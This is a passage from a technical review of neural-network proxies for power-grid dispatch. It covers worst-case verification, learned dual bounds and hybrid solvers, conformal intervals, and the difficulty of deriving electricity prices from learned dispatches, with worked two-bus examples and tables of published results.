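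If the resulting bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the slopes of the lines (the α) or splits neurons into on and off cases, using multipliers (the β) to enforce each split. It can also split the input range. The 2026 tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, used the program to check whether DC dispatch proxies keep every generator within its limit. Their method could be more than 100 times faster than Gurobi. To check every limit in one run, they added layers to the network that compute the smallest margin to any limit, using the identity min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). The program could not include separate constraints such as power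 balance at each bus, so they worked out how to move these into the objective with dual variables.

Cost gaps are harder for these programs because calculating one also requires a feasible dispatch to compare against. Chen and colleagues used a general solver because, they note, the specialized programs don't always support the constraints this requires. They suggest combining their method with α,β-CROWN in future work.

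AC physics makes the encoding nonlinear. According to *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), earlier researchers could not compute the exact worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) therefore computed upper bounds on the worst violations instead, and trained the network to lower them by adding a fast version of the CROWN bound to the training penalty. For a 793-bus model that predicts every voltage, this cut the upper bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage, which Giraud and colleagues say may still be too high for widespread use.

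Much of that improvement may come from the network being easier to bound rather than behaving better. In 5,000 test cases, the worst voltage violation was 0.01 per unit for the ordinary network and 0.05 for the one trained with the bound. The original ceiling of 53 was thousands of times larger than anything in the test data. Such ceilings were loose partly because computing time was limited.

### How far a repair might have to move a dispatch

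A proxy's output may need a large correction before it is feasible. On the two-bus grid, a proposal of 105 and 45 MW needs a shift of 5 MW from A to B. The projection error is the smallest correction that restores feasibility, and the worst-case projection error is its largest value over the whole range of demands.

The compact formulation does not work here because a solver free to choose any feasible dispatch while maximizing the distance would choose a faraway one instead of the nearest. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, uses duality to turn the inner minimization into a maximization, so that both levels maximize. Gurobi then found the worst case, with proof, on grids of 3 and 14 buses. On 37-bus grids, the remaining gap between the upper bound and the worst error found was 55% at best. Bounds from CROWN began to save time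 at 14 buses, so they may help more on larger grids, but the method is still far from handling a network of realistic size.

### Whether to rely on a worst-case guarantee

A tight guarantee would cover demands that no one had thought to test, and a proxy with a small enough worst-case gap would need no cost check in operation. Developers can also use verification to find where a model fails. Venzke and colleagues found that the worst inputs were at the edges of the load range. On three grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of every load's range reduced every worst-case figure to less than 20% of its original value. Developers can therefore improve the guarantee by training a model on a wider range of loads than it will meet in operation.

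The guarantee applies only to the neural network and the grid that the verifier encoded. A line outage changes how power flows, and retraining changes the neural network. Either one requires a new verification, which is a serious drawback if each run takes hours.

Klamkin and colleagues object to using verification to screen proxies for adoption. They point out that a proxy with an average gap below 1% can have a worst-case gap above 100%, and call the conclusions from such screening "overly pessimistic". Verification doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs. The solver can set some loads high and their neighbors low in whatever pattern produces the largest gap, and real demand may never follow that pattern. Random testing gives a better estimate of how often large gaps occur. If none of 100,000 randomly drawn cases has a gap above 2%, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about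 3 in 100,000 do, provided that future demand resembles the test data.

That condition is a weak point, though, because in a heat wave many loads approach their maximum together, which puts the grid near the edge of the range just when mistakes are most expensive. Rare failures are a good reason to check each answer as it arrives, as Klamkin and colleagues propose, rather than skip checking, because a model that is nearly always good will seldom need the solver. Verification in advance is more useful during development, for comparing models and finding inputs to train on, where a bad input found in a minute can be more useful than an upper bound of $236 million.

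## Can a learned model supply a certificate with each dispatch?

To check the cost of each dispatch as it arrives, an operator needs dual variables for the same demands. A second neural network, called a dual proxy, can predict them, which gives a lower bound on the least possible cost. The bound holds even if the predictions are poor, but it is too loose to be useful unless they are accurate.

### Completing the dual variables

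A network's raw outputs are rarely admissible. Each generator limit and line limit has its own dual variable, and equations tie these to the other dual variables. For each generator, the dual variable of the lower limit minus that of the upper limit must equal the reduced cost. A network that predicted every dual variable separately would slightly violate these equations, so the bound computed from its outputs would not be guaranteed to hold.

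The network in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2024) therefore predicts only some of the dual variables, and a fixed formula calculates the rest in a step called dual completion. The paper proves that this step always produces an admissible set of dual variables if every unknown has finite limits, and that the best completion gives the highest bound the predicted values allow.

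For economic dispatch with soft line limits, Klamkin and colleagues use this completion:

```
predict      λ, and a π between −M and M for every line
lines        μ_lo = max(0, π)      μ_up = max(0, −π)
generators   r = c − λ − (Φ A_g)ᵀ π
             z_lo = max(0, r)      z_up = max(0, −r)

bound = λ D + (Φ A_d d)ᵀ π − Fᵀ (μ_lo + μ_up) + Pminᵀ z_lo − Pmaxᵀ z_up
```

As before, λ and π are the dual variables for the balance of total supply and demand and for the line flows, and r is the reduced cost. μ and z are the dual variables for the line and generator limits. D is total demand, A_d records which bus each load is connected to, and M is the penalty per megawatt of overload. The max(0, …) terms serve the same purpose as the minimization in the earlier formula for the bound. On the 9,241-bus grid, the network predicts 16,050 numbers and the formulas give another 34,988.

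Suppose a dual proxy for the two-bus grid predicts λ = 50 and π = −29, when the exact value of π is −30. Generator A's reduced cost is then 20 − 50 + 29 = −1, so its upper limit gets a dual variable of 1. Generator B's reduced cost is zero. The lower bound is 50 × 150 − 100 × 29 − 200 × 1 = $4,400 an hour, which is $100 below the least cost.

### Why smoothing helps in training

Developers train a dual proxy to make its average bound over many sets of demands as high as possible. They don't need solved cases for this. No bound can exceed the least cost, so a higher bound is always closer to it.

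The bound is difficult to train on because it has a sharp peak. On the two-bus grid with λ fixed at 50, the bound rises by $100 for each dollar increase in π until π reaches −30, then falls by $100 for each further dollar. The slope is as steep a cent from the peak as a dollar from it, so it doesn't indicate how close the peak is, and training tends to step back and forth over it. Sharp peaks are typical because a generator running between its limits must have a reduced cost of exactly zero, where max(0, r) has its kink.

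Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Interior Point Optimization Learning*, round off the peak. They add a small multiple w of the logarithms of the limits' dual variables to the training objective, a device borrowed from interior-point solvers. The completion still has an exact formula. For an unknown with limits l and u and reduced cost r, it is:

```
a = w / (u − l)
z_lo = a + r/2 + √(a² + (r/2)²)
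z_up = a − r/2 + √(a² + (r/2)²)
```

The difference z_lo − z_up is still r. When w = 0, the formulas reduce to max(0, r) and max(0, −r). When w is above zero, both dual variables change gradually as r passes through zero, and the slope shrinks as training approaches the peak. Smoothing lowers the bound slightly, so the hybrid solver described below uses the smoothed formulas in training and the unsmoothed ones in operation.

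Some other training methods don't combine well with a repair layer. Jacobs's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Self-Supervised Learning with Formal Guarantees for Energy Systems Optimization* (2025), started with a method that adjusts the predicted dual variables according to how far the dispatch violates each constraint. The repair and completion layers removed the violations, so the dual network lost the information it needed. Jacobs then trained that network directly on the bound.

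### How tight the predicted bounds are

The completion step greatly affects the quality of the bound. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck compared their method with DC3, a general method for training networks under constraints, on random linear programs with 5 to 30 constraints. Their method's average gap between the bound and the true optimum was 0.07% to 1.93%, depending on problem size, while DC3's was 20% to 275%. DC3 is designed to satisfy the dual constraints, but it has no way to choose the best of the many completions that satisfy them. Both gaps grew with the number of constraints, probably because the network then has more numbers to predict.

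Van Hentenryck reports results for DC dispatch on much larger problems, with hard line limits. The table shows how far the predicted bound was below the least cost in 5,000 test cases per grid, averaged over ten training runs.

| Buses | Mean shortfall | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 0.23% | 2.15% | 13.76% |
| 2,869 | 0.25% | 3.73% | 10.26% |
| 6,470 | 0.50% | 1.96% | 6.95% |

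With a mean shortfall of 0.25%, the bound can certify most good dispatches to within 1%. Where the shortfall is largest, the bound is still valid, but an operator could not use it to certify even an optimal dispatch to within 5%.

### The hybrid solver

Klamkin and colleagues combine a dispatch proxy, a dual proxy and a conventional solver. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 1%, and the software handles each case as follows:

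```
1. Predict a dispatch and repair it.  Calculate its cost.
2. Predict λ and π and complete them.  Calculate the bound.
3. gap = (cost − bound) / bound
4. If gap ≤ tolerance, return the prediction.  Otherwise, solve the case.
```

Every answer is then within the tolerance, because the software has either proved this or replaced the prediction with the solver's optimum. The user can change the tolerance without retraining. Worst-case verification, by contrast, gives one figure for the whole model, which the user has to accept or reject.

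On the two-bus grid, the proposal of 95 and 55 MW costs $4,650, and the predicted bound from the earlier example is $4,400. The duality gap is $250, or 5.7% of the bound. The dispatch costs $150 more than the minimum and the bound is $100 below it, but the software can compute only the total gap. With a tolerance of 5%, it would call the solver, although the dispatch is only 3.3% above the minimum cost. Errors in the dual proxy can cause unnecessary solver runs like this one, but they cannot make the software accept a dispatch that is outside the tolerance.

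The cost in step 1 includes penalties for overloaded lines, and on a large grid the penalty for a small overload can fall within the tolerance. Suppose demand is 250,000 MW and power costs $20 per megawatt-hour on average. One percent of the hourly cost is $50,000, which equals the penalty for 33 MW of overload at $1,500 per megawatt. An operator who wants no overloads should reject any dispatch that has one, whatever its gap. The software has already calculated the flows, so this test takes almost no extra time.

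The same pattern works outside power grids. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. A solver for this problem explores a tree of partial choices and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best split found so far. For each branch, a neural network computes an upper bound on the total weight, and this bound is valid by construction. The software calls the conventional solver Mosek only when the bound is too loose to discard the branch.

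### Training for a chosen tolerance

Klamkin and colleagues train the two proxies together to minimize the average duality gap, which is the cost minus the bound. This amounts to lowering the cost and raising the bound, and neither network's training signal depends on the other's performance. Training them together is useful because the gap measures progress without any solved cases. Unlike an average cost alone, an average gap of 0.3% shows how much room for improvement is left.

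The developers can therefore draw new demands for every round of training. Training took 5,000 rounds of 20,480 cases, or about 102 million cases. Finding the optimal answers for the 9,241-bus grid would have taken 24 processors three and a half days at the speed of the solver in the developers' tests, while training took 70 minutes on one graphics processor.

A lower average gap doesn't always mean fewer solver runs. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and two cases have gaps of 0.4% and 1.2%. If further training changed both to 0.9%, the average would rise from 0.8% to 0.9%, but the software would no longer have to solve the second case. Klamkin and colleagues therefore also tried a training loss that counts only the part of each gap above a target ε:

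```
loss = average of max(gap − ε, 0)
```

A case already within the target contributes nothing, so training concentrates on the cases that would go to the solver.

### Results on 240,000 cases

Klamkin and colleagues tested the hybrid solver on batches of 240,000 cases, the number needed to simulate one day hour by hour in 10,000 scenarios. The three grids are based on the European transmission system. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid solver was than the conventional solver alone, averaged over training runs with different random starting weights.

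| Buses | Training loss | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | average gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | 1% target | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | average gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | 1% target | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | average gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | 1% target | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

Training toward a 1% gap made the hybrid solver faster at tolerances of 1% and 2% on every grid, but slower at 0.5%. The effect was extreme on the 1,354-bus grid, where the speedup at 0.5% fell from 168 to 1.9. Training did not reward reducing a gap below 1%, and many gaps evidently ended up between 0.5% and 0.8%, since the same models were 1,000 times faster at a tolerance of 0.8%. Training on the average gap or setting a lower target would therefore be better for a user who may later want a stricter tolerance.

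Using predictions as starting points for a solver gives much smaller speedups. Klamkin and colleagues cite speedups of 2 to 25 times from earlier work of that kind. That approach still runs the solver on every case, while the hybrid solver skips this step for nearly all of them.

### How much work is left for the solver

The reported speedups imply how much of the original solver work remains. Let s be the time spent on fallback runs, as a share of the time the solver would need for the whole batch:

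```
speedup = T_solver / (T_model + s × T_solver)
s = 1 / speedup − T_model / T_solver
```

On the 9,241-bus grid, the solver alone takes 711.2 seconds for the batch and the proxies take 0.64 seconds, so the last term is 0.0009. With a tolerance of 0.5% and a speedup of 82, the fallback share s is 0.0121 − 0.0009 = 0.0112, or about 1.1%. The batch then takes 8.6 seconds, 8 of them in the solver. With a tolerance of 1% and a speedup of 925, s is about 0.02%, and the solver runs for 0.13 of the 0.77 seconds. At 2%, s is zero to within rounding, because the speedup of 1,113 is already the most that the proxies' running time allows.

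These are shares of solver time, which may differ from shares of cases. If the failed cases took as long as average ones, about 2,700 of the 240,000 would have gone to the solver at 0.5% and about 40 at 1%. But a batch cannot finish until its slowest case is done, so 0.13 seconds could also be the time for a single difficult case.

The speedup is also sensitive to failures. If 10% of the solver work remains, the hybrid solver can be at most 10 times faster, however fast the proxies are. To be 1,000 times faster, it has to avoid at least 99.9% of the work.

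### What the speedups depend on

The proxies ran on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor, while the baseline was an open-source solver on 24 ordinary processor cores. The solver's time assumes a perfect division of the work and leaves out problem setup. Both choices favor the solver, but the hardware difference favors the proxies much more. One core needs roughly 0.02 seconds to check feasibility and the dual bound on the 9,241-bus grid, so 24 cores would need about 200 seconds for the batch. Well-optimized code could be several times faster, but most of the thousandfold speedup still comes from the graphics processor. Klamkin and colleagues did not test a solver that runs on a graphics processor.

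The hybrid solver also needs large or frequent batches to save time overall. Training for the 9,241-bus grid takes 70 minutes and each batch saves just under 12, so the solver makes up its training time after about six batches.

Only demand varied between the cases, while the generators' costs and capacities and the layout of the network stayed the same. On a real grid, the available wind and solar power also changes all the time, and lines go out of service. For the 9,241-bus grid, Klamkin and colleagues scaled all loads by a common factor between 60% and 100% of a reference level, then varied each load separately by up to 20%. They chose the top of the range by raising demand in steps of 10% until the problem had no solution, so the tests include cases where the grid is close to its limits.

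The dispatch problem was also simpler than the one an operator solves, with soft line limits, no reserve requirement and no constraints for outages. Covering every single-line outage on the 9,241-bus grid would add a dual variable for each line after each outage, about 258 million, which is far too many for a network to predict. The software could set most of them to zero, which would leave those constraints out of the bound. The bound would still be valid, but it would be looser wherever an omitted constraint affects the cost. No test has yet shown whether a dual proxy could identify the few constraints that do.

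### Unfamiliar inputs

The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. The software calculates the cost and the bound from the demands, limits and prices of the current case, and weak duality holds for every case. If conditions change in a way the developers didn't anticipate, the predictions may be poor, but the gap will then be large and the solver will take over.

Suppose maintenance reduces the limit of the two-bus line from 100 to 60 MW, and the proxies, which were not trained on this change, return the same answers as before. The dispatch of 95 and 55 MW now overloads the line by 35 MW. At $1,500 per megawatt of overload, its cost rises from $4,650 to $57,150. With λ = 50 and π = −29, the bound is 7,500 − 60 × 29 − 200 × 1 = $5,560, which is $140 below the new least cost of $5,700. The gap is more than 900%, so the software solves the case. If the software still used the old limit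 of 100 MW, it would calculate the old gap of 5.7%.

The speedup is not guaranteed, because it depends on how often the predictions are good. For example, Jacobs's thesis used paired predictions of dispatches and dual variables to try to speed up the planning of new power plants with Benders decomposition. This method alternates between proposing which plants to build and calculating what it would cost to run them. Each set of dual variables gives a lower limit on the running cost of every possible plan, and the method uses these limits to choose its next proposal. Jacobs kept all the theoretical guarantees but found no conclusive speedup, because the proposed plans led to dispatch problems that differed from the training data.

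A failed prediction adds little time. Even if every prediction for the 9,241-bus grid failed, the hybrid solver would take 711.8 seconds instead of 711.2. The larger risk is to an operator who has planned on the speedup. A simulation that normally finishes in a second could take 12 minutes during an unusual storm, when the operator most needs the result. Retraining can help if there is some warning. Klamkin and colleagues describe training a model each day on the range of demand forecast for the next day.

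### Tighter gaps that hold with a stated probability

A duality gap usually overstates the waste in a dispatch because it includes the error in the bound. A user who has solved a few thousand similar cases can measure the typical overstatement and correct for it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes this correction with a known error rate.

In *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) start from the interval between the dual bound and the cost of the proposed dispatch, which always contains the least cost. They solve 5,000 calibration cases to see where in the interval the least cost falls. They then move the ends of the interval inward by fixed amounts, chosen so that the narrower interval still contains the least cost in 90% of the calibration cases. On the two-bus grid, the certified interval might run from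 $4,400 to $4,650. If the calibration cases supported raising the lower end by $60 and lowering the upper end by $90, the new interval would run from $4,460 to $4,560.

The table shows the average width of the intervals on three grids, as a percentage of the least cost.

| Buses | Certified interval | 90% interval | Share of test cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.410% | 0.187% | 90.3% |
| 118 | 0.281% | 0.103% | 90.0% |
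| 1,354 | 3.949% | 1.037% | 89.7% |

The 90% intervals are less than half as wide. The improvement on the 1,354-bus grid is the hardest to interpret, because the certified width there varied greatly between runs. Li and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to one of the ten runs, in which the dispatch model trained badly.

The 90% is an average over all cases, so the intervals can do much worse in some groups of cases. In the basic version of the method, the adjusted intervals contained the least cost in only about half of the cases with the tightest certified intervals. A fixed adjustment that is reasonable for a wide interval can remove most or all of a narrow one. Li and colleagues corrected this by leaving certified intervals below a minimum width unchanged.

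The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. When the line limit drops to 60 MW, a certified gap widens, so the operator can see the problem. A conformal interval is still computed with the old adjustments, and nothing in the calculation shows that they no longer apply. An operator could reasonably use conformal intervals to decide which simulations should get more computing time, where being wrong one time in ten does little harm. They are a poor basis for accepting individual dispatches, because the operator cannot tell which intervals are wrong.

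A probabilistic guarantee is more attractive when proof is slow, and solvers for problems with yes/no decisions often find the best answer long before they can prove it is the best. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) trains a network to estimate, from the solver's progress, how far its current best answer is from the optimum, and stops the solver once the estimate is low enough. The answers were within 0.1% of the optimum with 95% probability. The speedup exceeded 60% on five of six families of problems and was 8% on the sixth. The method needs solved cases for training, so it can only speed up problems that solvers can already finish.

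## Why can prices not be read off a feasible dispatch?

If a dispatch is exactly optimal, an operator can usually work out the prices from it, because the price at every generator running between its limits must equal that generator's cost. But a learned dispatch is almost never exactly optimal. On the two-bus grid, a cost of $3 an hour above the optimum is enough to make this calculation fail.

### From dual variables to prices

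In the PTDF version of the DC model, the LMP at bus i combines λ, the dual variable for total supply and demand, with the dual variable π of each line:

```
LMP_i  =  λ  +  Σ_lines  Φ_line,i × π_line
```

The energy term λ is the same at every bus. The sum is the congestion term. Only full lines contribute to it, because complementary slackness makes π zero for any line below its limit, so every bus has the same price when no line is full. The DC model ignores line losses, so the formula has no term for them.

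On the two-bus grid with 150 MW of demand, λ is 50 and π is −30. The PTDF is 1 at bus A and 0 at bus B, so the prices are $50 − $30 = $20 at A and $50 at B. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets for testing trading algorithms, computes its prices from a solver's dual variables with the same formula, apart from sign conventions and an extra term for shortages. *Congestion Price Uncertainty From Interconnection Queue by Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) does the same and describes this as the practice in real markets.

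The operator pays each generator the LMP at its bus and charges each consumer the LMP at its bus. Here, consumers pay 150 × 50 = $7,500 an hour, A receives $2,000 and B receives $2,500. The remaining $3,000 is congestion rent, the value of moving 100 MW from a bus where the LMP is $20 to one where it is $50.

Settlement prices have to meet several requirements. *Machine Learning for Electricity Market Clearing* (2022) lists revenue adequacy (consumers' payments cover the payments to generators) and cost recovery (no generator is paid less than its costs). Generators should also be willing to follow the dispatch. Hua and Baldick (2016), in *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing*, say that prices "support" a solution if each participant maximizes its profit by following it. At prices of $20 and $50, both generators on the two-bus grid break even at any output, so they have no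 reason to deviate, although the operator still has to tell them how much to produce.

*On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* (Sun and Cote, 2026) states two general results about locational marginal prices (LMPs). If generators maximize their profits at LMPs, the resulting dispatch has the lowest cost. Conversely, every lowest-cost dispatch has LMPs at which generators maximize their profits by following it. Both results assume that participants take prices as given, and neither covers a dispatch that is only close to the cheapest.

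### A dispatch that no prices support

Suppose a proxy returns 99.9 MW for A and 50.1 MW for B. This costs $4,503 an hour, only 0.07% more than the minimum. As with the proposal of 95 and 55 MW, no pair of prices supports this dispatch. The generators' outputs require prices of $20 at A and $50 at B, but the line has 0.1 MW of unused capacity, which requires equal prices at both ends.

Any prices the operator chooses will leave someone with a reason to deviate from the dispatch. The table shows how much profit each participant forgoes per hour by following it, with the line treated as a trader who buys power at A and sells it at B.

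| Price at A | Price at B | Generator A | Generator B | Line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $20 | $20 | $0 | $1,503 | $0 | $1,503 |
| $35 | $35 | $1,501.50 | $751.50 | $0 | $2,253 |
| $50 | $50 | $3,003 | $0 | $0 | $3,003 |

Prices of $20 and $50 are the best choice. At these prices, neither generator could earn more by changing its output, and the $3 is the congestion rent on the unused 0.1 MW. An operator who inferred prices from the dispatch would see that the line is below its limit, set one price for both buses, and leave the generators with at least $1,503 of lost profit.

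The operator could treat any line above, say, 99.5% of its limit as full. This rule gives the right prices here but can fail in other cases. If demand at B is 99.9 MW, the cheapest dispatch also puts 99.9 MW on the line. Generator B then produces nothing, and the correct price at both buses is $20. Treating the line as full would allow any price at B between $20 and $50.

### The duality gap as lost profit

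The totals in the table are also the duality gaps at those prices. When both prices are $35, for example, the dual bound is $2,250, which is $2,253 below the cost of the dispatch.

The equality follows from the earlier formula for the gap, which has one term for each unknown. A generator's reduced cost is its own cost minus the LMP at its bus, so its reduced cost times its output is its profit with the sign reversed. Its term in the gap is therefore the most it could earn at the given prices, minus what it earns by following the dispatch. The same reasoning applies to lines and congestion rent:

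```
gap  =  Σ_generators (largest possible profit − actual profit)
      + Σ_lines      (largest possible rent − actual rent)
```

Hua and Baldick state that when the balance of supply and demand is the only shared constraint, the gap equals the generators' total lost profit. With line limits, they note, it also includes a shortfall in the operator's revenue. Ahunbay, Bichler and Knörr (2022) treat transmission operators as market participants in *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets*, so their version covers buyers, sellers and lines together.

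By strong duality, the best prices reduce lost profit to the dispatch's excess cost. If a feasible dispatch costs $3 an hour more than the optimal one, lost profit is at least $3 an hour at any prices and exactly $3 an hour at the best prices.

The certificate limits the sum of the losses but not how they are divided, so a small total can still be a large loss for one participant. If the dispatch for a large grid costs $5 million an hour, a gap of 0.5% is $25,000 an hour. A 100 MW generator running at full output would lose that whole amount if the price at its bus were $250 per megawatt-hour below its cost.

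Operators already compensate some generators for such losses. Chen, Norambuena and Tong (2026), in *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market*, distinguish make-whole payments, which cover a generator's losses when its revenue is less than its offered costs, from lost-opportunity payments, which also cover profit it could have made. An operator using a certified dispatch could offer lost-opportunity payments and know that they would total no more than the gap. But such payments effectively give generators at the same bus different prices, are hard for outsiders to see, and can encourage generators to bid strategically.

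### When several prices fit the same dispatch

Even an exactly optimal dispatch does not always determine the prices. Suppose demand at B is exactly 100 MW. Generator A produces all of it, B produces nothing and the line is full. The cost is $2,000 an hour. With a price of $20 at A and any price b between $20 and $50 at B, both generator terms in the dual bound are zero, which leaves:

```
bound  =  100 b + (20 − b) × 100  =  2,000
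```

The gap is zero for every such b, so all these prices support the dispatch. But consumers pay between $2,000 and $5,000 an hour, depending on which price the operator publishes. The difference goes to congestion rent. It doesn't affect the gap, because consumers' demand is fixed and the line is already at capacity.

The range exists because the cost curve has a kink at 100 MW. One more megawatt-hour would come from B at $50, while using one less would save only $20 at A. If the market defines the LMP as the cost of one *more* megawatt-hour, the price at B is $50, but a solver may return a different value. *A Stochastic Electricity Market Clearing Formulation with Consistent Pricing Properties* (2015) reports prices separately for two versions of the simplex algorithm because both gave the same quantities, but more than one set of prices fit them.

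A dispatch can leave prices undetermined when there are fewer equations than unknowns. The unknowns in the LMP formula are λ and one π for each full line. Each generator running strictly between its limits gives one equation, since the price at its bus must equal its cost. At 150 MW of demand, the two-bus grid has two unknowns and two equations. At 100 MW, B is at zero and only A gives an equation, so the price at B can vary.

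If each generator's cost rises quadratically with its output, the cheapest dispatch is unique, but the prices may not be. For example, if A's marginal cost were $20 at 100 MW and B's were $50 at zero output, the price at B could be anything between $20 and $50. This contradicts Dvorkin and Fioretto (2023), who argue in *Price-Aware Deep Learning for Electricity Markets* that quadratic costs make prices unique.

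### Why accurate bounds can hide inaccurate prices

Demand is almost never exactly 100 MW, but the kink also affects price predictions near that point. When demand rises from 99.9 to 100.1 MW, the cheapest dispatch changes by only 0.2 MW, while the price at B jumps from $20 to $50. An ordinary neural network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. At some demands near 100 MW, it will predict a price between $20 and $50.

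Suppose demand is 100.1 MW and a dual proxy predicts prices of $20 per megawatt-hour at A and $35 at B. These prices give a lower bound of $2,003.50 an hour, and the least cost is $2,005, so they can certify that the optimal dispatch is within 0.07% of least cost. But they are badly wrong as settlement prices. Consumers would pay $3,503.50 an hour instead of $5,005, and generator B would lose $15 on every megawatt-hour it sold.

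How much a price error loosens the bound depends on how far participants would want to depart from the dispatch in response. At 150 MW of demand, pricing A at $21 instead of $20 lowers the bound by $100, because generator A would want to produce another 100 MW. At 100.1 MW of demand, pricing B at $49 instead of $50 lowers it by only $0.10, because B would want to produce just 0.1 MW less.

A tight bound is therefore weak evidence of accurate prices. Van Hentenryck's learned dual variables gave bounds 0.25% to 0.5% below the least cost on average, but that test measured only the bounds. Prices could be tested directly with PGLearn, in which Klamkin and colleagues included the solver's dual variables partly to support research on electricity markets.

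### Predicting which lines are full

*Machine Learning for Electricity Market Clearing* tried to get exact prices from a learned model by having it predict something simpler. A neural network looks at the loads and classifies each line as full or not full. The software then solves a set of linear equations:

```
flow = limit             on every line classified as full
marginal cost = LMP      for every generator between its limits
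total output = total demand
```

The method assumes the operator already knows which generators are at a limit. If this classification is right, the equations give the exact dispatch and prices without optimization.

One wrong classification can make both the dispatch and the prices wrong. Suppose the marginal costs on the two-bus grid rise with output, as 0.2 p_A at A and 30 + 0.4 p_B at B. With 150 MW of demand, the correct answer is again 100 and 50 MW, at prices of $20 and $50. If the network fails to classify the line as full, the equations require a single price and give 150 MW from A, nothing from B and a price of $30 at both buses, with the line 50 MW over its limit.

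In tests on a 118-bus grid, the results depended greatly on which generators were running. For one combination of generators, the network made almost no mistakes and the prices were nearly exact. For the hardest combination, the number of misclassified lines was as high as a quarter of the number of full lines, and the prices were wrong in a significant share of cases. Larger training sets tended to produce more misclassifications but better prices, probably because missing one line with a large dual variable distorts prices more than missing several with small ones.

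Prices from this method nearly always brought in enough revenue to pay the generators, but those payments did not always cover every generator's costs. Every generator recovered its costs in 80.8% of cases when the loads varied by 1%, in 35.2% when they varied by 5%, and in only 6.0% when they varied by 10%. The network may not have caused all of these failures, because a generator that has to run at its minimum output can lose money at exact LMPs too.

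*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Electricity Markets* (Ferrando, Pagnier and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to an 1,814-bus model of the New York grid, where the neural network also predicts which generators are at their limits and where the operator has to cut off load or wind power. The neural network misclassified at most 0.04% of lines, but only about 15 of the 2,203 lines regularly reach their limits, so one that never predicted a line at its limit would also be right more than 99% of the time.

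In most of the conditions tested, over 90% of buses had acceptably small average price errors. In the worst condition, a windy February midnight with the most variable wind, some prices were wrong by more than $30,000 per megawatt-hour. The network had misclassified 3.4% of wind farms and 9.4% of generators, and Ferrando and colleagues link the price errors to the misclassified wind farms. On the New York grid, large errors tended to cluster at buses around a misclassified line or wind farm.

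Even under these conditions, every case passed the revenue test, and fewer than 1% of the generators running between their limits failed the cost-recovery test. The equations set the price at each of these generators equal to its marginal cost whether or not the classification is right, so passing these tests is poor evidence that the prices are correct.

More recent work on marginal emissions illustrates how much error one missed line can cause. A marginal emission rate is the extra pollution from serving one more megawatt-hour at a bus, and like an LMP it depends on which lines are full. On a 300-bus grid, *Congestion Structure and Exceedance Bounds for Locational Marginal Emissions* (2026) left out one full line at a time. The median error was 3.4% and the worst was 44%. Including lines that were not full took extra simulations but caused no error. In the linear equations for prices, including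 such lines can cause errors, because the equations force every listed line to its limit.

### Predicting prices directly

A network can also predict the LMPs themselves. Jami, Kardoš and colleagues (2023), in *AI Driven Near Real-time Locational Marginal Pricing Method*, trained several kinds of model on grids of 30 to 1,888 buses. Average errors stayed within 6%, even when the researchers removed a line or a generator at random or cut all line capacities by 10%. The models were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a solver. But Jami and colleagues acknowledge that the data included very few cases in which the grid was near its limits. Prices are easiest to learn when no line is full, because there is then only one price to predict. These results are therefore weak evidence about congested hours.

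Newer models predict both the dual variables and the dispatch, but on small grids. *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) uses one network to predict the dual variables of the limits and another to calculate the dispatch from them. *A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-form Solutions to Quadratic Programs* (2025) presents its tests on grids with 6, 30 and 57 buses as a proof of concept.

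### Price errors from small forecast errors

Prices can also be wrong when an exact solver uses inputs from a learned model. Dvorkin and Fioretto trained a network to forecast a wind farm's output, solved the DC dispatch problem with the forecast, and compared the resulting LMPs with those for the true output. They used the same wind data on six test grids, scaled to the size of each wind farm. The errors in the table are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors.

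| Buses | Wind farm (MW) | Forecast error (MWh) | Price error ($/MWh) | Price error in worst 10% of cases | Price error after price-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 4.08 | 8.62 | 37.70 | 8.33 |
| 39 | 1,500 | 5.94 | 11.15 | 31.21 | 10.19 |
| 57 | 600 | 2.31 | 11.03 | 34.64 | 10.72 |
| 73 | 1,000 | 4.02 | 5.12 | 16.21 | 4.24 |
| 118 | 500 | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.32 | 2.88 |

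The forecasts were off by less than 0.5% of the wind farm's capacity on every grid, but the price errors ranged from $0.62 to $11.15 per megawatt-hour. Part of the range comes from different price levels, since the average price was $43 on the 14-bus grid and $149 on the 39-bus grid. Congestion also matters, and the 14-bus grid, which had the smallest errors, was the only one where no line was ever full. On the 118-bus grid, a few buses accounted for most of the price error, while most buses had almost none.

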